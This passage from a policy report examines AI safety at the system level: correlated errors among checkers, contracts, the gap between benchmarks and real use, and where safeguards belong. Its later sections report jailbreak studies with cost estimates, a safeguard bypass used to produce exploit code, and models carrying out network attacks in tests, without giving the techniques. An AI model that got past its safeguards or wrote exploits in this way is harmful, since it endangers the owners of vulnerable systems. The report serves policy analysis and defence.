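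Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when two equally accurate checkers always fail together. For two checkers that each miss 5%, the formula comes to 0.25% plus 4.75% times ρ. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 1.7%, nearly seven times the figure for independent checkers.

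Buying the second checker from a different developer helps only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, using a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The average correlation between two models was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. For the hospital's checkers, that difference would reduce joint misses from about 2% to 1.5%. In the study, mixing families reduced the rate at which both models accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9%, but slightly increased that rate when a second type of classifier was used.

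Better checkers would make a larger difference. If each missed 2% instead of 5%, joint misses would fall to about 0.75% even at a correlation of 0.36. This is another reason to think that model quality still matters when several models work together. Unfortunately, more accurate models also tend to share more of their mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

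Other subjects show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

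Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges with average error correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

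Knowing how often pairs of checkers fail together isn't enough to work out how often three will. Suppose three checkers review eight faulty orders, each misses four, and every pair has two misses in common. All three might have missed the same two orders, or there might be no order that all three missed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and recommends measuring joint failure directly. In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, but at least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly. When Chen asked 79 of the same science questions without answer options, every model failed the same 10, so shared failure depends heavily on the form of the task.

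Nearly all these figures come from exam-style questions, so a hospital would have to test its own checkers on its own orders. It would also have to look for sources of error outside the models. If both checkers read the same outdated body weight from the patient's record, they will approve the same wrong dose even if they were trained differently. A fixed dose limit in the pharmacy software, or a nurse who weighs the patient, is a better second check because it is likely to fail for different reasons.

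### Certificates with conditions attached

Engineers build safe systems out of separately certified parts using assume-guarantee reasoning, in which every part has a contract. The contract's assumption describes what the part's surroundings must provide, and its guarantee describes what the part will do if they provide it. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a part as fulfilling its contract if the guarantee holds in every state that the assumption allows, so the part can do anything in other states without breaching the contract.

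*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and it guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit. An engineer who joins the two parts has to confirm that the policy service guarantees what the agent assumes.

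Contracts also make parts replaceable. According to *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), one contract dominates another if it assumes less and promises more, so a part that meets the stronger contract can replace the old one. *Pacti* (2023) describes how contracts let separate teams design their parts independently and at the same time.

Contracts would have revealed the problem with the hospital's two agents. The paperwork agent's contract would guarantee that a clinician has seen every order it approves, assuming that a clinician wrote every order in the queue. Connecting the antibiotic assistant makes that assumption false, and a reviewer could discover this by comparing the contracts before either agent ran. Spera's theorem therefore rules out unconditional safety certificates for parts, but not conditional ones. Spera replies that assume-guarantee methods check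 a fixed combination against a stated requirement, while an agent's capabilities can grow as it runs.

### Which conditions do AI components meet?

AI agents come closest to meeting the first condition, a fixed interface. An agent affects other software through tool calls, which have defined fields that a program can check before the call runs. Xiao and colleagues attach their contracts to these calls without changing the model. Their software tracks the sequence of calls and blocks any that would break a contract, whichever model makes them. On four benchmarks it was competitive with AI judges and other guardrails. Such a contract can cap a refund or require prior approval, but it can't establish that the customer deserved the money. Xiao and colleagues call their work a first step towards composing agent contracts.

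A guarantee also has to be dependable. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never request an excessive dose, but software between the model and the pharmacy can block every such request. For properties too vague for a fixed rule, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Its example is a care robot with three layers of checks, on its plan, surroundings and movements. If each layer's guarantee holds at least 99% of the time, all three hold together at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are correlated, because failure rates of at most 1% each add up to at most 3%.

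The 99% is hard to establish. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so its record is not the set of independent trials that ordinary statistical methods require. Bensalem and colleagues list establishing such figures as an open problem, along with keeping guarantees valid as conditions drift and extending them to groups of agents.

The list of assumptions also has to be complete, which was a problem long before AI. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because of an unwritten assumption about its leg sensors. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must prove that an operation respects its contract before the operation runs. The guarantee still depends on a description of every relevant change during execution, including changes from outside. The hospital would need to know about every program that can write to its order queue.

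Finally, a certified part must stay unchanged, or change only in ways that preserve its contract. The self-updating scaffolds that Zhang and colleagues tested do neither. A new model version is also a problem, because nobody can show that it assumes less and promises more than the old one across everything a doctor might ask. A hospital could lock the model version, switch off self-updating and recheck the contracts before each change, but it would then wait longer for improvements, including safer models.

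## How well do model tests predict what happens in use?

Language models score well on medical exam questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK that tested whether the models also help people decide if they should see a doctor. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and imagined having them at home. They then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

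The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The control group's 47% in the table comes from The Decoder, a technology news site.

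| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People without a model | 47% | about the same as people with a model |

People with a model did worse than the control group at naming conditions, even though the models could name them almost every time.

Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of the time when they had the full scenario. The rest happened after the models gave their advice. They suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of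 these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation for the first loss. It argues that medical benchmarks start from a case that someone has already written up, while much of a doctor's work is getting the information from the patient. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

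The 60-point gap probably overstates the problem a little. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours longer lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people wrote the answers in both groups. The gap for choosing a course of action was also much smaller. The participants were paid volunteers, and someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it more carefully than they did, or less carefully.

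### Would a cheaper test have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests predicted how well people did with the models. The first test gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer in the matching scenario.

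The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none. Their scores for naming conditions did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

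Simulated people have the same weakness in other kinds of research. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published experiments on humans. Where the original experiment had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one.

### Newer models and better-trained users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone could hardly change the main result, because the old ones already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Any improvement would have to come from better conversations, with questions from the model about symptoms the user left out and advice that is easier to use.

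Developers can change how often an assistant asks for context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary health assistant with one designed to seek context. The ordinary assistant asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for the context-seeking one. Users preferred the context-seeking assistant and found it more helpful, but this does not establish that they made better decisions.

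Several newer studies have tested models without human users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering questions about breathing problems, but that all three sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care.

The form of the question can also change the result. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, advised waiting a day or two in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that work with five general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models gave the right advice 63.6% of the time in the original exam-style format and 70.1% of the time when the questions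 read like ordinary messages from patients. The test used only 17 scenarios, so the difference is a rough estimate.

The user's training may matter more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which details to mention and can judge a list of suggestions. Training may not explain all of the difference from Bean and colleagues' results, because the cases also differed, but a hospital should not assume that a trial with the public predicts how its doctors will do.

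### What benchmarks leave out

If people struggle to pick out a model's good suggestions, a useful benchmark would measure whether the model helps them do it. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who describe behaviour in use as B = f(M, S, C), looked for this in an audit of 16 benchmarks. They considered eight aspects of working with a user:

- clarifying vague requests
- letting the user steer how the model works
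- helping the user check the answer
- remembering earlier parts of the conversation
- building a shared understanding
- dividing the work of fixing misunderstandings
- adapting to the individual user
- fitting a realistic workflow, with rules and review

Two outside coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on each aspect and agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. No benchmark got any credit for measuring whether a model helps users check its answers, and only one, τ-bench, got partial credit for letting users steer. WildBench takes its tasks from over a million logs of real chatbot conversations, but it marks single replies against a checklist, so it does not measure how a conversation develops.

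The zero for checking answers depends on a strict reading. One coder gave partial credit to HELM, a broad benchmark that includes measures of explanation, and the other gave none, which became the final score under the audit's rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues also took some of the eight aspects from their own earlier work and chose benchmarks for their relevance to the argument. The audit is good evidence that popular benchmarks neglect the user, but it cannot show that adding the missing aspects would make benchmarks better at predicting results in use.

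A single score can also hide how a system reached it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a robot controller that researchers restricted to two settings, full on and full off. It matched ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks, but switching a real machine between those extremes can damage it.

### The same instructions, three different results

Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment on scaffolds. They gave three models 15 requests each on medical, legal and technical subjects, under four sets of standing instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 requests left out something important. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer to those 12 requests.

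| Standing instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 requests but did not improve GPT-4o's. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, although the differences between its scores could be due to chance. An integrator who tested the instructions on Claude would have been wrong to expect the same improvement from the other two models. The size of a scaffold's effect therefore depends on the model, so no standard correction can turn a model's score into a prediction for a product.

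Each figure is an average of only 12 transcripts, and the scaffolds were only instructions, with no memory, retrieval or tools. No users took part, so the experiment did not test whether higher scores help people catch mistakes. GPT-4o's flat 0.33 is also puzzling, because Vishwarupe and colleagues rate another of its replies 2. That reply, which the paper uses to illustrate the checking instructions, comes from a separate conversation about potassium supplements and gives a confidence level, its assumptions and ways to verify the advice. It was not part of the blinded test, but it suggests that the 0.33 may depend on the exact requests or settings.

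A larger study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 US adults one of three chatbots in the Google Health App to help them prepare for a medical appointment. The chatbots differed only in their standing instructions. Clinicians rated the two with detailed instructions as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and people who used those two more often felt prepared. Clinicians rated all three similarly high for medical safety. The detailed instructions made the chatbot more useful without making a clear difference to its safety, at least for a fairly low-risk task.

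Scaffolds can have a larger effect on agents, because an agent's errors add up over many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. It would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If the scaffold checks every step and corrects half of the errors, the figure rises to about 78% (0.995⁵⁰), with no change to the model. Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly, since they sometimes correct their own mistakes and sometimes repeat them.

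It is hard to compare models by their scores as agents because the scores also depend on the scaffold, the software through which a model acts. *CogArena* (2026) put four models through psychology experiments on web pages, using the same browser-control scaffold for all of them. It acknowledges as a limitation that the differences it found are between combinations of model and scaffold. A model that did badly might do better with a scaffold that suited it.

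### A tested system may not stay the same

Even a careful test of the right combination can go out of date. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that the system in use is still the one the testers examined. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

The hospital's antibiotic assistant could change in several ways. It might store a note that one consultant prefers high doses and then apply it to another consultant's patients. The developer might replace the model while the product keeps its name. Or the pharmacy might start recording a drug in milligrams per millilitre instead of milligrams per dose, so that a tool the assistant relies on returns different numbers. Only the model replacement is an update to the assistant, so if the hospital retests only after updates, it will miss the other two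 changes.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, for example about a limited set of tasks or about how much an agent varies between runs, provided that the methods mature. They recommend setting conditions under which each piece of evidence expires and naming an owner for the uncertainty that remains. Some of the evidence would have to come from the system after release.

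### Counting events on the road

Data from real use also have problems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records on self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars to report their mileage and disengagements, the occasions when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. People use these counts to judge which cars are safer, although California's motor vehicle department says its reports are not meant for comparing companies.

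A count means little without exposure, the number of opportunities for the event to happen. If one company reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles and another reports 40 in 10 million, the second has four times as many crashes but less than half the crash rate. The federal crash reports do not include the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and several reports may describe the same crash.

Disengagement rates can mislead too. The first company may have driven in a crowded city and the second on wide, dry suburban roads, and companies differ in how much they record. A higher rate also does not necessarily mean more danger, because a cautious test driver who takes over early will produce more disengagements than a careless one.

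Lin and colleagues regard a study of Waymo's cars as stronger evidence. It covered 7.14 million miles without a human driver and compared the crash rate with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison depends on how well the benchmarks match the roads and conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo was also involved in the analysis, though few others could have supplied data on that many miles. Severe crashes are so rare that measuring a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. Lin and colleagues present no new crash data. They show what the public counts cannot prove, but do not measure how often regulators or companies have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

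The hospital could make the same mistake with rejected drafts. If doctors rejected 6% of the assistant's drafts last month and 2% this month, the drafts may have improved, the hospital may have started using the assistant for simpler cases, or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

### Why developers still test models

Model tests avoid several of these difficulties. Every model gets the same questions, the tester knows how many were asked, and other researchers can repeat the test. Tests are also cheap enough to run on every new version, and they give results before the product can harm anyone.

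Trials with people are much slower. Bean and colleagues published their results 16 months after they finished collecting data, by which time developers had released newer models. The team also had to replace 111 participants because of software faults. Trials in clinics are harder still. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 114 patients began a conversation with a diagnostic chatbot before an appointment and 100 completed the study. They tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients, and people over 60 made more than half of its urgent visits. The results may therefore not apply to many of the clinic's own patients, let alone to those at other clinics.

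Model tests also help explain what goes wrong in a trial. Bean and colleagues needed the models' score of 94.9% when tested alone to tell whether people got bad answers because the models lacked medical knowledge or because the conversations failed, two problems that need different remedies.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that developers need comparable results, but think current practice puts comparability ahead of validity. They propose testing different models under the same published scaffold. This would make comparisons fairer, but the results would apply only to that scaffold, and their experiment suggests that a different scaffold could change the models' ranking.

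In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model separately from the rest of its system will become increasingly impractical, because companies often do not disclose how their products work and the parts may not separate easily. They also expect the results of such tests to become less informative, and recommend testing the system as a whole. They acknowledge the drawback that a better scaffold then makes the model appear more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

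The "system" that Burnell and colleagues test includes built-in tools, but not the doctors or the night rota of a hospital ward where it might be used. They say that nobody should treat their tests as a substitute for trying a product in the work it will do.

### Matching the test to the claim

A product can do better than its model alone. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with the right instructions, and a scaffold can also give a model a calculator or a current drug database. Vishwarupe and colleagues want each claim to rest on evidence from its own level, and they add that evidence from a lower level gives only an "upper bound" for a claim about a higher one. That is wrong if it means a product can never outperform its model. A low model score is a reason to investigate, but neither a low score nor a high one settles how the product will perform.

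| Kind of test | What it can support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone on fixed questions | This version answers these questions more or less accurately than another model | People will reach the right answer by using it |
| Model with its scaffold | This software completes these tasks with these tools and settings | It will still do so after its memory or tools change |
| Controlled trial with people | People like the participants do better or worse with the product on these tasks | Other users, or users of a later version, will get the same result |
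| Records from real use | These events happened this often, and the rate was higher or lower than in a comparable group | The product is safe because the count is low |

A good exam score is a reason for the hospital to shortlist a model. To claim that the assistant reduces dosing errors, the hospital has to compare similar wards with and without the assistant, count orders as well as errors, and record which version it used.

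## When should oversight focus on the model?

Testing can reveal that a product is dangerous, but someone still has to decide where to put the safeguard. It could go into the model's training, into software that the developer runs around the model, or further downstream, as with the fixed dose limit in the hospital's pharmacy software. The dispute over whether safety is a "model property" is largely about this choice.

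### What a model cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, where the model never receives the link or attachment that makes an email malicious. They therefore want the main defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can check the link itself, and they work just as well on emails that people wrote.

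Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about bioweapons and disinformation. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, are ordinary questions in synthetic biology. A propagandist could ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

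Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, including seemingly harmless misuse such as students getting a model to do their homework. They consider it sensible to study models when the worry is that people rely on flawed medical or legal advice. The exceptions they name include sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text.

They consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile tradeoff for preventing intimate images made without consent, even though a model cannot verify consent. A safeguard in the model can therefore be worthwhile even when context is missing, depending on how much harmless use it would block. Most users lose little if a model refuses to generate nudes, but refusing all emails would ruin an office assistant.

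The bioweapons example also sets a very high standard, which is that the developer must be sure of never helping a terrorist. Meeting that standard would require blocking all bioengineering. A developer that only aims to make a terrorist's work harder has more options.

### Dobbe's objection to general-purpose AI

Dobbe objects to general-purpose AI itself, because of what software safety specialists call the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the weight a steel bridge can hold, so designers keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure often leads them to add another layer of software instead of rethinking the design. Eventually they are limited by how much people can understand. Dobbe cites Leveson's view that the most serious problems arise when nobody knows what a program should do or avoid doing.

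Large generative models are an extreme case. Their developers cannot fully explain how they work, and integrators build products on them while far removed from the people who know the job. Dobbe concludes that a simpler model, or another solution altogether, may make more sense in many safety-critical settings. The hospital, for instance, could calculate doses with a small program and have a pharmacist read every rule in it.

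That is good advice for calculating doses, but it makes "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron only in the sense that nobody can show a product to be safe for every possible use. The hospital needs the product to be safe for one use, and can restrict a general-purpose model to drafting antibiotic orders below a fixed limit. Dobbe's objection is also partly about the model, which is a little awkward given his view that safety belongs to the whole system. The model's generality and obscure workings make every product built on it harder to analyse.

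### The case for acting on the model

O'Keefe, who wants some safeguards in the model and others elsewhere, writes that choosing the best place takes skill and careful consideration. This is sensible but leaves open which cases call for acting on the model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give more specific reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worry that the most capable general-purpose models might one day help a non-expert make a biological weapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. Several of these researchers worked at companies that build such models.

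The first argument for focusing on the model is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more training, but particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly. Researchers dispute how often this really happens. Nobody can test every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step turned out to make it much better at some problems.

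Attackers also keep looking for ways around the safeguards on a released model, and its abilities can spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using sample answers from an OpenAI model. They later took their model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code for repeating the work remained available.

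Anderljung and colleagues argue that rules for hospitals or power stations would miss some of these dangers, because criminals do not work in a regulated sector. But they accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's premise, writing that whether an output is harmful may depend almost entirely on context developers cannot see. They want safeguards before, during and after release. The two sides disagree mostly about how much to do before the context is known.

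Acting on the model also lets a developer correct a fault in every product that takes the update, so no hospital has to discover the fault for itself. A bad change spreads just as widely, though, and a hospital that tested the old version has to test again.

A model's faults and tendencies also carry over into every product built on it. Anderljung and colleagues mention that a user discovered an obscure string of characters that made GPT-3 malfunction, years after the model's release. Other products built on the same version presumably had the fault too, and few integrators would have thought to look for it. A tendency to deceive users would be far more serious. The scaffold and the ward affect whether such a tendency does any harm, but only the developer can remove it from all the products at once.

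The last reason to focus on the model applies when anyone can download its weights. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anyone can then run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot close an account or withdraw a faulty version. Safeguards run by others, such as email scanners, still work, and Khawam thinks export controls can help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. But the tests before publication are the developer's last chance to hold the model back.

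### What has changed since 2024

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models' ability to find software flaws automatically added little cybersecurity risk. That judgement is out of date for the most capable models. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that two years before its 2026 tests, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In those tests, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks after testers gave it network access and instructed it to attack.

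*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and that its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This fits Anderljung and colleagues' warning that dangerous abilities can arise unintentionally. The abilities were not a complete surprise, given the trend, and Anthropic found them before general release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations.

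Anthropic did not need to examine any customer's network to decide that a general release was too dangerous. This is a problem for the strong thesis that facts about a model settle almost no safety questions. But the decision did not settle whether any particular product was safe. The selected organisations were also supposed to use the model to find and repair flaws before similar models became common. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 recommendation that developers treat attack tests as an early warning for defenders.

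The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the emphasis on restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and leads people to neglect the defences of the systems under attack. The second criticism is only partly fair to this programme, whose purpose was to repair software. It would apply to a government that restricted a model and then did nothing to protect its hospitals.

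In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Small AI classifiers check users' requests and the model's outputs. They block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones such as looking for software flaws, and a margin of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic said at the launch that a weaker model would answer the blocked requests, and that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

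These classifiers are part of the scaffold, not the model, though the developer runs them and they cover every customer. People arguing about model-level safety often don't distinguish the model from its developer. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that defences would have to go outside the model, but these are still far upstream of the computers that attackers target.

A company that hosts a model can also get some of the context that the model lacks. It can check who its customers are. It can also review hundreds of past requests from one account, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging each request as it arrives. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, recommends that developers report on their safeguards for each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model, and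 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate why.

Safeguards also vary widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of the same attacks on four leading models, run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as techniques that get a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. For hacking with Grok, the cost was $24. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000.

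The estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert might do better. They also measure the models' trained refusals together with filters and monitors, so they don't show how much the refusals contribute. Still, a gap this large means that developers can do a lot to prevent misuse, and that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 do not protect a hospital's network from someone using Grok, so the hospital needs a minimum standard for all developers or better defences of its own, and preferably both.

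### The US restrictions of 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone the same day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of why access to Fable 5 was suspended. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers very little they did not already have. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring risk this way, by comparing a new model with existing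 tools. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter it received gave no details of the government's concern.

Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

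The episode shows how far-reaching and how blunt an intervention on the model can be. The reported weakness was in the safeguards around Fable 5, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to defend their systems. The order had this effect only because Anthropic hosted both models. If the company had published the weights, the order could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

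Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An executive order of June 2 had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the government had created such a system anyway. In it, Adam Conner accepts that governments may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants published rules and court review. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released its framework for new models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much weight officials give to a model's abilities,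 its safeguards or its intended users.

### Deciding where a safeguard belongs

When deciding where a safeguard should go, it helps to ask whether the harm depends on context, who has the information to recognise it, and who can prevent it with the least burden. Lawyers call this last party the "least-cost avoider". The burden should include the harmless requests that the safeguard blocks and the work of everyone who has to put it in place.

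| Risk | Does the harm depend on context? | Who can recognise it? | Who can prevent it most cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | No | Anyone who sees the request or the image | The developer, for every product at once |
| Attacks that exploit software flaws | Yes, because defenders ask for the same help | The company hosting the model, in part, and the owner of the software under attack | The developer or host by limiting access, and the software's owner by repairing flaws |
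| A dose based on an old body weight | Yes | The integrator and the hospital | The integrator, by checking the date of the weight |

Whether to refuse a request for sexual images of children does not depend on the user's purpose, so there is little reason to leave the decision to thousands of separate integrators. The developer can train the model to refuse and can also add a filter. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the safeguard has to be in the model itself, because others can run the model without the filter.

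Defending against software attacks requires safeguards in several places, because nobody has all the information. The developer can test a model's abilities before deciding who gets access, the host can vet customers and block suspicious requests, and software owners can fix the flaws. The best division of this work changes over time. When only one model can find a certain kind of flaw, restricting access to it gives defenders time to make repairs. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the restriction protects very little and still hinders defenders, so the money is better spent on repairs.

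Retraining the model would do little about the outdated body weight, because the model may never receive the date of the measurement. The integrator can add a single date check that covers every hospital using the product, though each hospital still needs someone to weigh patients at night.

The same double dose would need a different remedy if the model had made an arithmetic error. That error could occur in any hospital using the model, and the developer is best placed to correct it. The hospital should still keep its fixed dose limit, which takes little effort to maintain and works in the meantime.

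## How do other fields oversee AI inside larger systems?

Medicine, heavy industry, finance and biology all had safeguards around dangerous work before anyone connected a language model to it. Many of those safeguards are outside the AI model, but the fields differ a good deal in what people approve and who can stop the work.

| Field | Approval before use | Checks during use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
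| Medical devices (US) | The regulator authorises a product for a stated use | Manufacturers and hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | The manufacturer, the hospital, or the regulator by ordering a recall |
| Industrial control | The operator accepts the equipment, under any rules for its sector | The operator logs inputs and outputs and compares them with safe limits | The operator |
| Financial markets | Regulators authorise firms, not usually their models | Firms, exchanges and regulators watch trades, prices and suppliers | The firm, or the exchange by pausing trading |
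| DNA synthesis | The supplier accepts or refuses each order | The supplier keeps records of orders and customers | The supplier, until it ships |

### Medical devices

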